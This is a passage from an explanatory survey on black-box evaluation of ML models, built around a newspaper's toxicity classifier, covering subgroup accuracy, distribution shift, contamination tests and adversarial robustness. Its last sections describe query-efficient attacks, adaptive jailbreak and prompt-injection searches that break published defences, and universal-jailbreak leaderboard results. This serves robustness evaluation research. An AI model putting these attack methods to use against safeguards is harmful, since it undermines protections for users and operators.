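Calculating this requires the probability of every token, so by the narrow definition it is a grey-box measurement, although HELM describes its access as black-box. It could not be calculated through the newspaper's API, which returns only a label. The result would also only weakly predict how well a model detects toxic comments in either dialect. HELM found that bits per byte on general text predicted accuracy on tasks poorly, and that OPT did no better than chance at detecting toxicity.

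Text answers are enough to compare accuracy directly. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) asked several models questions in Standard American English and African American English, and found that answers to the Standard American English questions were consistently more accurate, though only slightly on one benchmark. *DiaLLM* (2026) cites earlier work showing that toxicity classifiers flag dialectal text disproportionately often.

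### Doing without full annotation

Where HELM had no group labels, it substituted words in the test items, for example to turn Standard American English into African American English. This needs only the model's text outputs and works on almost any data set. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the altered items still come from one group's data and miss any more complex differences between the groups' writing that go beyond vocabulary.

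A language model can do the rewriting more freely. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) used a Llama model to rephrase questions about people's incomes as if a White woman, a White man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking. A second model then answered them correctly 70% of the time for both White groups, 60% for Black women and 75% for Black men. These figures are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions per group. If so, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 21 points between the best and worst groups, even if the model were equally accurate for all four. The observed gap was 15 points. Even a statistically reliable difference would be based on Llama's imitation of how Black women write, which may be a stereotype.

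Other methods look for groups that nobody has defined. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers of chest X-rays and of skin lesions. They used CLIP, a separate and publicly available model, to turn each image into a list of numerical features, added the classifier's output probabilities, and had an algorithm sort the images into 15 clusters. On chest X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some. No group was that low when they, instead, divided the same results by 20 recorded attributes, such as sex, age and other illnesses.

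For skin lesions, one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant images had an accuracy of 5%, so the classifier labelled nearly all the benign ones malignant. This is less surprising given that the clustering algorithm had access to the classifier's outputs. It could group images that the classifier labelled malignant, and where cancer is rare, most of those will be false positives. The clusters did match visible features such as lesion colour and size, so they were not just collections of errors. In the chest X-rays, though, the clusters matched no recorded attribute well, and an evaluator who finds such a cluster still has to work out what the images have in common.

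The method is grey-box because it uses the classifier's output probabilities but doesn't need its weights. An evaluator who gets only predicted labels could still cluster on the outside features, probably with less success. Both approaches need images labelled with the correct diagnosis to measure accuracy.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the amount of annotation needed. A person labels whether a few comments belong to a given group (a "slice"), a small classifier learns from those labels, and the person then labels the comments on which the classifier is least certain. On a set of online comments, 2% to 10% of the labels were enough for several slices. For comments that had drawn a "disagree" reaction, the best setup used 250 of 12,504 labels and predicted membership with 85.8% accuracy. Slices such as comments about women or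 Christians were easier to predict because they contain characteristic words. The researchers had defined these slices beforehand, so the experiment shows how to label a known group with few annotations, but it provides less evidence about finding an unknown one.

As originally run, the method depends on model internals, because the features that describe each comment come from inside Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama's weights are public, so the newspaper could use Llama to sort its comments and then test its own closed classifier on them, though this could miss patterns that only the closed classifier's internals would reveal. Sorting mistakes also distort the measured accuracy. If the classifier is right on 60% of a group's comments and 92% of all others, and 30% of the comments sorted into the group don't belong there, its measured accuracy on the group is about 70%.

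Choosing between models requires less annotation than measuring their performance on each group. Yang and colleagues selected among versions of a model by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels. In a case like the newspaper's, this is the lower of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments. Over six data sets, the selected versions' worst-group accuracy was an average of 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points when selecting by overall accuracy. The newspaper could select by worst-class accuracy with only the API and toxicity labels, but it would not learn how low the worst group's accuracy was.

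Measuring performance across subpopulations requires a sample of comments marked by group. With this sample, black-box access is enough to measure accuracy for each group, but not to determine whether a distribution shift caused a low score.

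## Why does a claim about distribution shift need knowledge of the training data?

The newspaper's classifier is 92% accurate on news comments and 84% accurate on gaming forum comments. The eight-point drop can be attributed to a shift from news to games only if the developer trained the classifier on news comments and not on forum comments. If the developer used both, forum comments are harder to classify, and if the developer used neither, both figures are for unfamiliar data.

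To decide whether to use the classifier on this forum, the newspaper needs only the 84%, which it can measure with labelled forum comments. Claiming that the classifier is robust to the shift from news to games also implies that its training data contained news comments and no gaming comments. This matters when the newspaper wants to predict how the classifier will perform on other unfamiliar text. A classifier that handled slang absent from its training data might also handle next year's slang, but there is much less reason to expect this if it was trained on gaming comments.

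A claim about distribution shift also requires the kind of comment to be new to the model, not just the particular comments. A comment posted on a gaming forum this morning can't have been in last year's training data, but it still comes from a familiar distribution if those data included a million older comments from gaming forums.

For models trained on huge collections of web data, even the developer may find it hard to say what counts as in-distribution. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, call this unclear and instead compare accuracy on two related test sets, whatever the model was trained on. The newspaper's eight-point gap comes from the same kind of comparison, but the gap alone doesn't show what caused it.

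### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on unfamiliar data as well, so researchers often ask whether a model does better there than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, set out the standard method. Researchers test many models on an in-distribution test set, which matches the training data, and on an out-of-distribution one, which doesn't. For many pairs of image test sets, the two accuracies lie close to a straight line after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)). The line predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy x:

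$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

Here w and b are the fitted slope and intercept, and expit is the inverse of logit. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose toxicity classifiers trained on news comments follow a line with w = 1 and b = −0.8. The newspaper's classifier has 92% accuracy on news and about 84% on the forum, as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is about zero. A rival with 80% on news and 72% on the forum has an effective robustness of 8 points, because the line predicts only 64%. The newspaper should still keep its own classifier, which is right 12 points more often on the forum. Effective robustness can help show whether a training method makes models generalise better,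 but it's a poor guide to which model to buy.

The newspaper would also need enough other classifiers to fit the line, and a line may not fit the results. Shi and colleagues mention shifts on which the relationship does not hold, and some on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution.

### When the reference test set changes the answer

The formula assumes that one test set is in-distribution for every model compared. Shi and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption is false by comparing models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC-15M, 15 million captioned images from the photo site Flickr. The YFCC models were CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Earlier researchers had credited CLIP models with unusually high effective robustness. The out-of-distribution test set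 was ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction of ImageNet's test images.

With ImageNet as the in-distribution test set, the YFCC models' line was above the ImageNet models' line except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models seemed more robust. The researchers then used a test set drawn from YFCC instead, and the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. The models' answers on ImageNet-V2 were the same in both analyses. A model tends to do worse on a reference test set that doesn't match its training data. This lowers the accuracy the line predicts for it elsewhere, so an ordinary score on ImageNet-V2 looks like extra robustness.

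Their remedy was to predict from both reference accuracies, x on ImageNet and y on YFCC:

$$\beta(x,y) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

Over four shifted test sets, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. In the same comparison with models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, the average fell from 6.0 points to zero.

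Some of this was bound to happen, because adding a second predictor to a regression never worsens its fit to the same models. Downloaded models that the researchers left out of the fit are better evidence. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Models produced by one method that averages the weights of two models also kept nearly 5 points on average. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this, because an averaged model's training distribution is unclear.

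They state that their method requires full knowledge of the training distributions, so it can't be used directly on models with private training data. The newspaper could test a closed classifier on any number of reference sets, but which one it called in-distribution could determine whether the classifier seemed more or less robust than its rivals. A vendor whose classifier was weak on news comments could even use those comments as the reference set and advertise the result as robustness.

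A good result on one shift is also weak evidence of robustness to another. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned images. Models trained on stock photographs from Shutterstock did best on sketches, those trained on images from Reddit did best on objects in unusual positions and settings, and no source was best on every shift. Models trained on an equal mix of two sources had robustness between that of models trained on each source alone. Their only reference was ImageNet, so the sizes of these differences are open to the objection that Shi and colleagues later raised.

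### LENS and the need to train one's own models

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by doing the fine-tuning themselves. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the English prompts by date, type of user (early or late adopter, light or heavy use) and place. From these groups they formed 192 pairs of training and target populations, with 64 differing in time, 56 in user group and 72 in place. They then fine-tuned three open base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

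For each pair, a model trained on A and an "oracle" trained on B answered 100 prompts from B, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The A-model lost 73% of comparisons on average. It lost 44% and won 37% for shifts over time, lost 87% and won 2% for shifts between user groups, and lost 88% and won 1% for shifts between places. The remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

A loss rate of 73% means that the model lost 73% of its comparisons with the oracle, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. A model whose answers were all acceptable but slightly worse than the oracle's would lose every comparison. Two equally good models that tied as often as those in the time comparison would each lose about 41% of the time, so the 44% loss rate there is a small effect. The effect is small partly by design, because the oracle for a given month trained on prompts from all months up to that one, so it shared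 much of its data with the A-model.

The results for user groups are harder to interpret. MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, with 1 meaning identical. User groups scored 0.61, periods 0.54 and places 0.05. User groups were the most alike, yet their loss rate was almost as high as that for places. One possible reason is that heavy users often sent prompts built from a template. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but an oracle might still have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

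No API could have supplied these comparisons, because they require a model that trained on A and not on B, and an otherwise identical model that trained on B. Seegmiller and Preum used the same base model, training set size and training procedure for both, so the main remaining difference was the choice of prompts. However, they controlled only the fine-tuning data. The base models' original training data may have included text like B's, although that would have helped both models.

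The newspaper could train a small classifier on forum comments and compare it with the vendor's. This would show which works better on the forum, but the newspaper couldn't attribute the difference to distribution shift, because the architectures differ and the vendor's training data is unknown.

### Items written after the training cutoff

If a developer states when its training data end, an evaluator can test the model on later material. This material is certain to be new to the model as long as the stated date is right and the developer hasn't updated the model since. Evaluators also compare accuracy on items from before and after the cutoff, and often take a drop as a sign that the older items, or something close to them, were in the training data. The comparison assumes that older and newer items are equally difficult.

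In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the form of the questions can affect whether a model's accuracy rises or falls after its training cutoff. They collected 20,277 physics and mathematics preprints from a 26-month period and had a language model write multi-step questions based on their theorems. Eight models did better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, by an average of 2.2 points. The researchers then blanked out terms in abstracts from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in. On this task, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, the accuracy of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

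They also had a language model rewrite problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Earlier work had found a clear drop after the cutoff on this benchmark, but the drop disappeared on the rewritten problems. A model may therefore have trained on the source of a question without showing any drop. A drop isn't proof of exposure either, because later problems may just be harder. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that black-box performance tests in general have to separate the effects of exposure from those of ordinary difficulty and sensitivity to the prompt.

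Even with a perfectly clean set of dated items, the newspaper would know only that the comments were new, not whether the developer had trained the classifier on older comments from the same forum.

### Contamination tests

Contamination tests are attempts to infer from a model's behaviour whether particular texts were in its training data. Most need grey-box access because they use token probabilities. Some use the probability the model assigns to the whole text, some use only the least probable tokens, and others compare the text's probability with how well it compresses. CoDeC, a more recent test, measures whether the model's confidence in a text rises when other items from the same data set come before it in the prompt.

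Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea behind CoDeC to work with text outputs alone. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeats the query with excerpts from similar documents placed before it. The excerpts tend to correct wrong predictions when the data set is unfamiliar, and to interfere with right ones when the model has memorised it. Only about one position in ten changes, so the method concentrates on tokens that also appear in the excerpts. Testing 16 positions in each of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

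The test had an AUC of 0.95 on 11 older open models with known training data. The AUC is the probability that a data set from the training data scores higher than one that wasn't in it, so guessing would give 0.5. CoDeC, which uses access to probabilities, had an AUC of 0.96. The unseen data sets were all more recent than the training data, so differences between older and newer text may have helped.

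The results on commercial models were much worse. The method requires the evaluator to write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered like an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, data sets that were probably in the training data scored close to control texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues explain that capable models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that the excerpts change few answers. Two of the models also had no published cutoff, so the control texts might have been in their training data. The newspaper's classifier returns only "toxic" or "fine", so it can't continue a text.

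Access to probabilities doesn't make the tests reliable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three methods that use probabilities, including CoDeC, on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. The most successful method on small data sets, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect set with a set that the model certainly hasn't seen, and assumes that both come from the same distribution. It wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, had trained on the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. This probably happened because the training and test portions of a benchmark differ slightly in style or difficulty. To establish a distribution shift with this method, an evaluator would first have to rule out a shift between the suspect set and the unseen set.

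### Models with open training data

Some developers publish their training data, which evaluators can then search. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data from its later training stages. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or a more general problem that includes it. They found at least one for 76% of the competition problems in the CodeForces benchmark and for every Python exercise in MBPP. The MBPP result is less surprising than it sounds, because many of the exercises are standard ones, such as flattening a nested list.

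The filters that developers use to remove test items from training data missed most of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters combined removed 10.9%. For MBPP, the combined filters removed 0.6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model had not seen in any wording. When duplicates were as rare as in the real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark barely changed, but this is a weak comparison because the model scored close to chance on it. A search for copies of the unseen items would find none, even though the model had trained on the same kind of problem.

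Training a model from scratch allows even tighter control. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos, so that typos would be entirely new to the model. They also describe typos as out-of-distribution for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when one word in twenty contained a typo. But a model trained on web text has surely read many typos. The drop in accuracy is a good measure of sensitivity to typos, but it could have occurred because typos make text harder to read, rather than because they were unfamiliar.

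An evaluator can use open models to measure how much a given shift tends to lower performance, but applying the result to a closed model requires assuming that both respond alike. Nguyen and colleagues give reason to doubt this assumption, because their models had the same architecture but differed in robustness when their training data differed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes even the simpler claim, about accuracy on the new population, is hard to check because labels are missing or arrive late. One way to estimate accuracy without them is importance weighting. Suppose the newspaper has labelled news comments from a distribution P and unlabelled forum comments from Q, with densities p and q. It can give more weight to the news comments that resemble forum comments:

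$$A_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,a(x,y)\right]$$

This works with black-box access, and P need not be the training distribution. But the formula holds only under *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. "You're trash" may be abuse under an obituary and banter between gamers, and reweighting news comments can't correct for that. The method also fails if the forum has kinds of comment that never appear under news articles, because there are no examples of them to reweight.

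Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the error in performance estimates when an evaluator assumes the wrong kind of change, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Their model predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which matches each new record to a labelled old one and assumes that both have the same label. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

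| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded zero activity for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when people's behaviour had really changed, but when a fault had erased their activity records, it treated active customers as inactive and likely to leave. Optimal transport made the opposite mistake. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better than either method. You can't tell from the inputs alone which change happened, because both lower recorded activity.

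Other methods use the model's confidence, which requires output probabilities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that confidence can stop reflecting accuracy under a shift, and that measures based on agreement between predictions may rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong. They therefore combine an image classifier's probabilities with those of a CLIP model. Their estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method. They too assume covariate shift, and they need labelled data from the original distribution to set a threshold.

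Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024) trained a small predictor of language model performance on token probabilities and results from other, labelled tasks (*Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data*). They assumed that the link between probabilities and performance carries over to the new task. On five small open models, the predictor's average error was 4.7 points, compared with about 40 for a method that counts answers above a confidence threshold. But guessing the model's average score on the other tasks gave an error of only 6.7 points, and labelling 64 examples gave an error of 4.8.

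Most evaluators can label at least 64 examples. If the newspaper labels 200 random forum comments and the classifier's true accuracy is 84%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is about 2.6 percentage points. The estimate requires no assumption about how the forum differs from the news pages.

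## Why does measuring adversarial robustness take many adaptive queries?

Few comments in a random sample from the forum were written to fool the classifier, so sampling can't measure accuracy under attack. The evaluator has to search the troll's possible rewrites with adaptive queries, and the number needed depends on how much each answer helps the evaluator choose the next query.

This is easiest to see with image classifiers, because an image is a list of numbers and an attacker can change each one slightly.

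### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Let F(x) be a score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the logarithm of the probability of a wrong label. The gradient of F lists how fast it rises with each input value. Someone with the model's weights can compute the whole gradient for little more than the cost of one query. Without them, the attacker can move a single value x_i up and down by a small amount h and compare the scores:

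$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x+h e_i)-F(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. This method, called central differences, takes two queries per input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. *ZOO* (2017), an early paper on black-box attacks, reports 536,406 queries per gradient for Inception-v3, a classifier that takes slightly larger images. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

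*ZOO* updated a few values at a time, using only a few queries for each update, and started with the pixels that seemed to matter most. The gradient estimates can be rough, since some successful attacks use only the sign of each entry in the gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues moved all the values at once in random directions. If u_1 to u_m are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ is a small step size, their estimate is

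$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[F(x+\sigma u_j)-F(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

For each direction, the attacker compares two opposite moves and shifts the estimate towards the one that scores better, by an amount that depends on the difference. With m directions, this takes 2m queries however large the image is, but it adds noise. For an image with d input values, the noise is about √(d/m) times as large as the gradient itself. For Inception-v3 and 25 directions, that is about 100 times, so nearly all of the estimate is noise. The search still makes progress because the noise mostly points in directions that barely affect the score and cancels out over many steps, while the small useful part consistently points towards higher scores. The whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient by central differences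 on the same network.

Some later attacks don't estimate a gradient. Random search, for example, tries a change and keeps it if the score improves. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found that random search worked best when there was a fixed limit on the size of the change.

### When the API returns only a label

If the API returns only a label, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the answer as it was, and every difference in the formulas above is zero. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a different image that already had the wanted label, and moved it gradually towards the original while keeping that label. To get a score, they added random noise to the current image n times and counted how often the label survived:

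$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\mu\delta_i)=t\big]$$

Here t is the target label, δ_i is random noise and μ sets the size of the noise. When the noise is added, an image far inside the region labelled t nearly always keeps its label, while one near the edge often loses it.

Each score now takes n queries, and each gradient needs many scores. With 50 noisy copies per score and 50 scores per gradient, one step takes 2,500 queries, compared with 50 when the API gives probabilities. The scores are also imprecise. A share estimated from 50 copies can have a standard error of 7 percentage points, and a small step may change the true share by less than that. This is why the median label-only attack took 234 times as many queries.

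An attack that gets more information from a model can still do worse than one that gets less. Suya and colleagues built an attack for APIs that return scores for only the top few classes. It beat the earlier attack for that setting but, in some tests, did worse than attacks that use only the label. The number of queries an attack needs therefore depends partly on how much work researchers have put into its setting, and it can fall as attacks improve, even if the model stays the same.

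An evaluator can also avoid most queries by attacking a substitute, a similar model with public weights, and sending only the finished inputs to the target. Whether those inputs fool the target depends on how similar the two models are. If the inputs fail, the evaluator can't tell whether the target is robust or the substitute was badly chosen. Substitutes are more useful for giving an adaptive search a good starting point. Suya and colleagues added them to an older attack, and the results overturned a newer paper's claim to have outperformed that attack.

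### Searching through text

Text can't be changed by a tiny amount, since no word is 1% further from "idiot". Replacing one word may do nothing or may change the answer completely. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most attacks on language models as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: a program, a language model or a person writes some candidate inputs.
2. Score: the attacker sends them to the target and rates the answers.
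3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: the attacker uses the results to change how the next candidates are written.

The second step is the hardest with black-box access. If the only score is success or failure, all failures look alike and the loop is little better than random guessing. In their search, Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each answer from 1 to 10. This works when the target is a chatbot, because a hesitant refusal differs from a flat one, but the newspaper's classifier gives the same answer, "toxic", to a rewrite that nearly got through and to one that had no chance.

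Text attacks from a few years ago needed very large numbers of queries. GCG, a 2023 method that uses gradients to choose which words to replace, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a 20-token string, or 256,000 queries per attack. It also requires access to the model's weights. HELM used 17,431,479 queries to test thirty models, which took $38,001 in commercial API fees and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open models. The same number of queries would have covered about 68 GCG attacks, or roughly two per model.

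### How much each answer reveals

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put the value of extra output into a formula. Let T be the fact that the attacker wants to learn, such as whether an attack succeeds, and Z everything the API returns for one query. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures, in bits, how much Z reveals about T on average. They argue that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs about

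$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. For a failure probability of 1%, the numerator is 6.6 bits. If each answer leaks 0.01 bits, the attacker needs about 660 queries, and if it leaks 0.1 bits, about 66.

They tested this on seven language models with attacks that tried to extract hidden instructions, get past safety training, or recover text that a model had supposedly unlearned. Attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding the scores behind the token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. On a log-log plot of the number of queries against the estimated leak, the slopes for adaptive attacks were between −0.97 and −1.03. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. Attacks that only rephrased the original request, without using the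 answers, needed far more queries, and their slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26.

Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, but it can't be one. An answer that fully revealed a yes-or-no fact would leak one bit and establish the fact in one query, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven. For weak signals, the inverse relationship holds to within a constant factor, and their measurements agree with it. So it matters in practice whether "black-box access" includes a model's written reasoning.

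The same idea explains why attacks that see only labels need so many queries. If 99% of the troll's rewrites are labeled "toxic", the average label carries at most 0.08 bits, because the attacker could have guessed nearly all of them. The label-only attack on images stays near the boundary between two labels, where the label is hardest to predict and each query gives the most information.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

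Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, further training on known attacks, filters that screen inputs or outputs, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

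The researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and set no tight limit on computing. One method trained a language model to write attacks, using 32 sessions of five attempts per test case. Another kept a pool of candidates and had a language model improve on them, eight at a time. For most of the defences, the success rate was above 90%. It was 100% against Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 71% against PIGuard, a filter. (A human competition in the same study also beat every defence it covered.)

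The next table compares one fixed attack template with the adaptive search on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. The search stopped after 800 queries.

| Target | Success of fixed template | Success of adaptive search | Median queries, successful searches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a Llama trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |
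| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The medians understate the number of queries the search needed because they exclude every task on which it failed. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the search failed on more than half of the tasks, so the median over all of them would be above 800.

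The fixed template is also a weak comparison. The search had up to 800 tries, and some of its extra successes may come from trying more often rather than from adapting. If an agent followed an unaltered injection one time in 200, sending it 800 times would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. As with fixed edits, the control is to send the unaltered attack as often as the search sends new ones. Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that adapting matters, since repeated rephrasing took far more queries, but they tested different models and attacks.

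Several of the attacks used more than black-box access in the narrow sense. The trained attacker's score against Circuit Breakers included the probability the model assigned to the harmful answer, and the search against the filters had access to their confidence scores. The search against MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions, relied on the agent's visible behaviour. It succeeded on 76% of tasks when the attacker had no knowledge of the defence, and on 95% when the attacker had the paper and the code. Documentation can therefore help an attacker even if the API returns no extra information.

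A defense that lowers the attack success rate can also make the model less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it. Evaluators therefore need to consider attack results alongside performance on ordinary tasks.

Adaptive search can also exploit the judge's mistakes, because it favours whatever scores well. Against one defence, the trained attacker of Nasr and colleagues learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without showing any real weakness. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand. Without this check, an evaluator may report the judge's errors as weaknesses in the model.

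### Tests built on known attacks

A static test fixes its attacks before the target has answered anything. Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the largest recent example, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in over 100 million ways, and tested 1,500 combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The test used 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, in five domains.

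Testing every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 more, and the researchers tested those that still remained on all 72 requests in the domain. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. They used the models' answers to choose which attacks to keep testing, but not to rewrite any attack.

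| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The failures of Grok and Gemini are solid evidence of weakness because they required no search tailored to either model. Finding one universal jailbreak by random draws cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The comparison between models is also informative, since all of them faced the same pool of attacks. The automated judge counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of successes may be higher.

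The two zeros are harder to interpret. The report gives a lower bound of $14,200 per domain on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for these models, if one exists. That figure applies to an attacker who draws combinations from this pool and tests them in this way, and an adaptive attacker might pay less. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't guarantee security. They left out adaptive methods because of the cost, but they note that these can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop working.

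On AgentDojo, the fixed template ranked the four models without added defences in roughly the same order as the search did, but it greatly underestimated how often an attacker could succeed. Against GPT-5 Mini, the template scored 0% in all eight configurations tested, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show which were more robust. The search succeeded on 47% to 81% of tasks in those configurations.

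Known attacks also become less useful over time, since developers can train against them or block them. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched against widely shared prompts, so they mostly rewrote the published techniques instead of copying them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

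### Is the measurement still infeasible?

The number of queries per attack has fallen a lot since HELM. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to rewrite test items on whether one sentence follows from another, and it cut the target's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. The attacker first has to learn from the target's answers, and an evaluator should count those queries too. The table compares several searches with HELM's total.

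| Search | Target | Queries per attack | Attacks that HELM's total would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, label only | Image classifier | 2.7 million (median) | 6 |
| GCG, with gradients | Language model | 256,000 | 68 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, all probabilities | Image classifier | 11,550 (median) | 1,500 |
| Nasr and colleagues, adaptive search | AI agents | Up to 800 | 21,800 |
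| Chen and colleagues, trained attacker | Language model | Up to 20, plus training | 870,000 |

These attacks have different goals, so the table gives only a sense of scale. At 800 queries per attack, running 100 attacks on each of thirty models would take 2.4 million queries, or 14% of HELM's total. A query may now cost more than it did in HELM, because the target can be an agent that takes many steps and the attacker also pays for the language models that write and rate the candidates.

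Published figures may also overstate how well attacks work on real services. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) write in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* that recent papers report success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries on image classifiers. They found the attacks less effective against cloud APIs, and they blame common mistakes in how researchers evaluate attacks. Ilyas and colleagues still fooled Google's image-recognition service in 2018, although it returned at most ten labels, with scores that were not probabilities, and Google had published no full list of labels. Commercial services may also limit how fast a customer can send queries, and an outside attacker may send fewer to avoid suspicion. An evaluator who has the provider's permission might avoid both problems.

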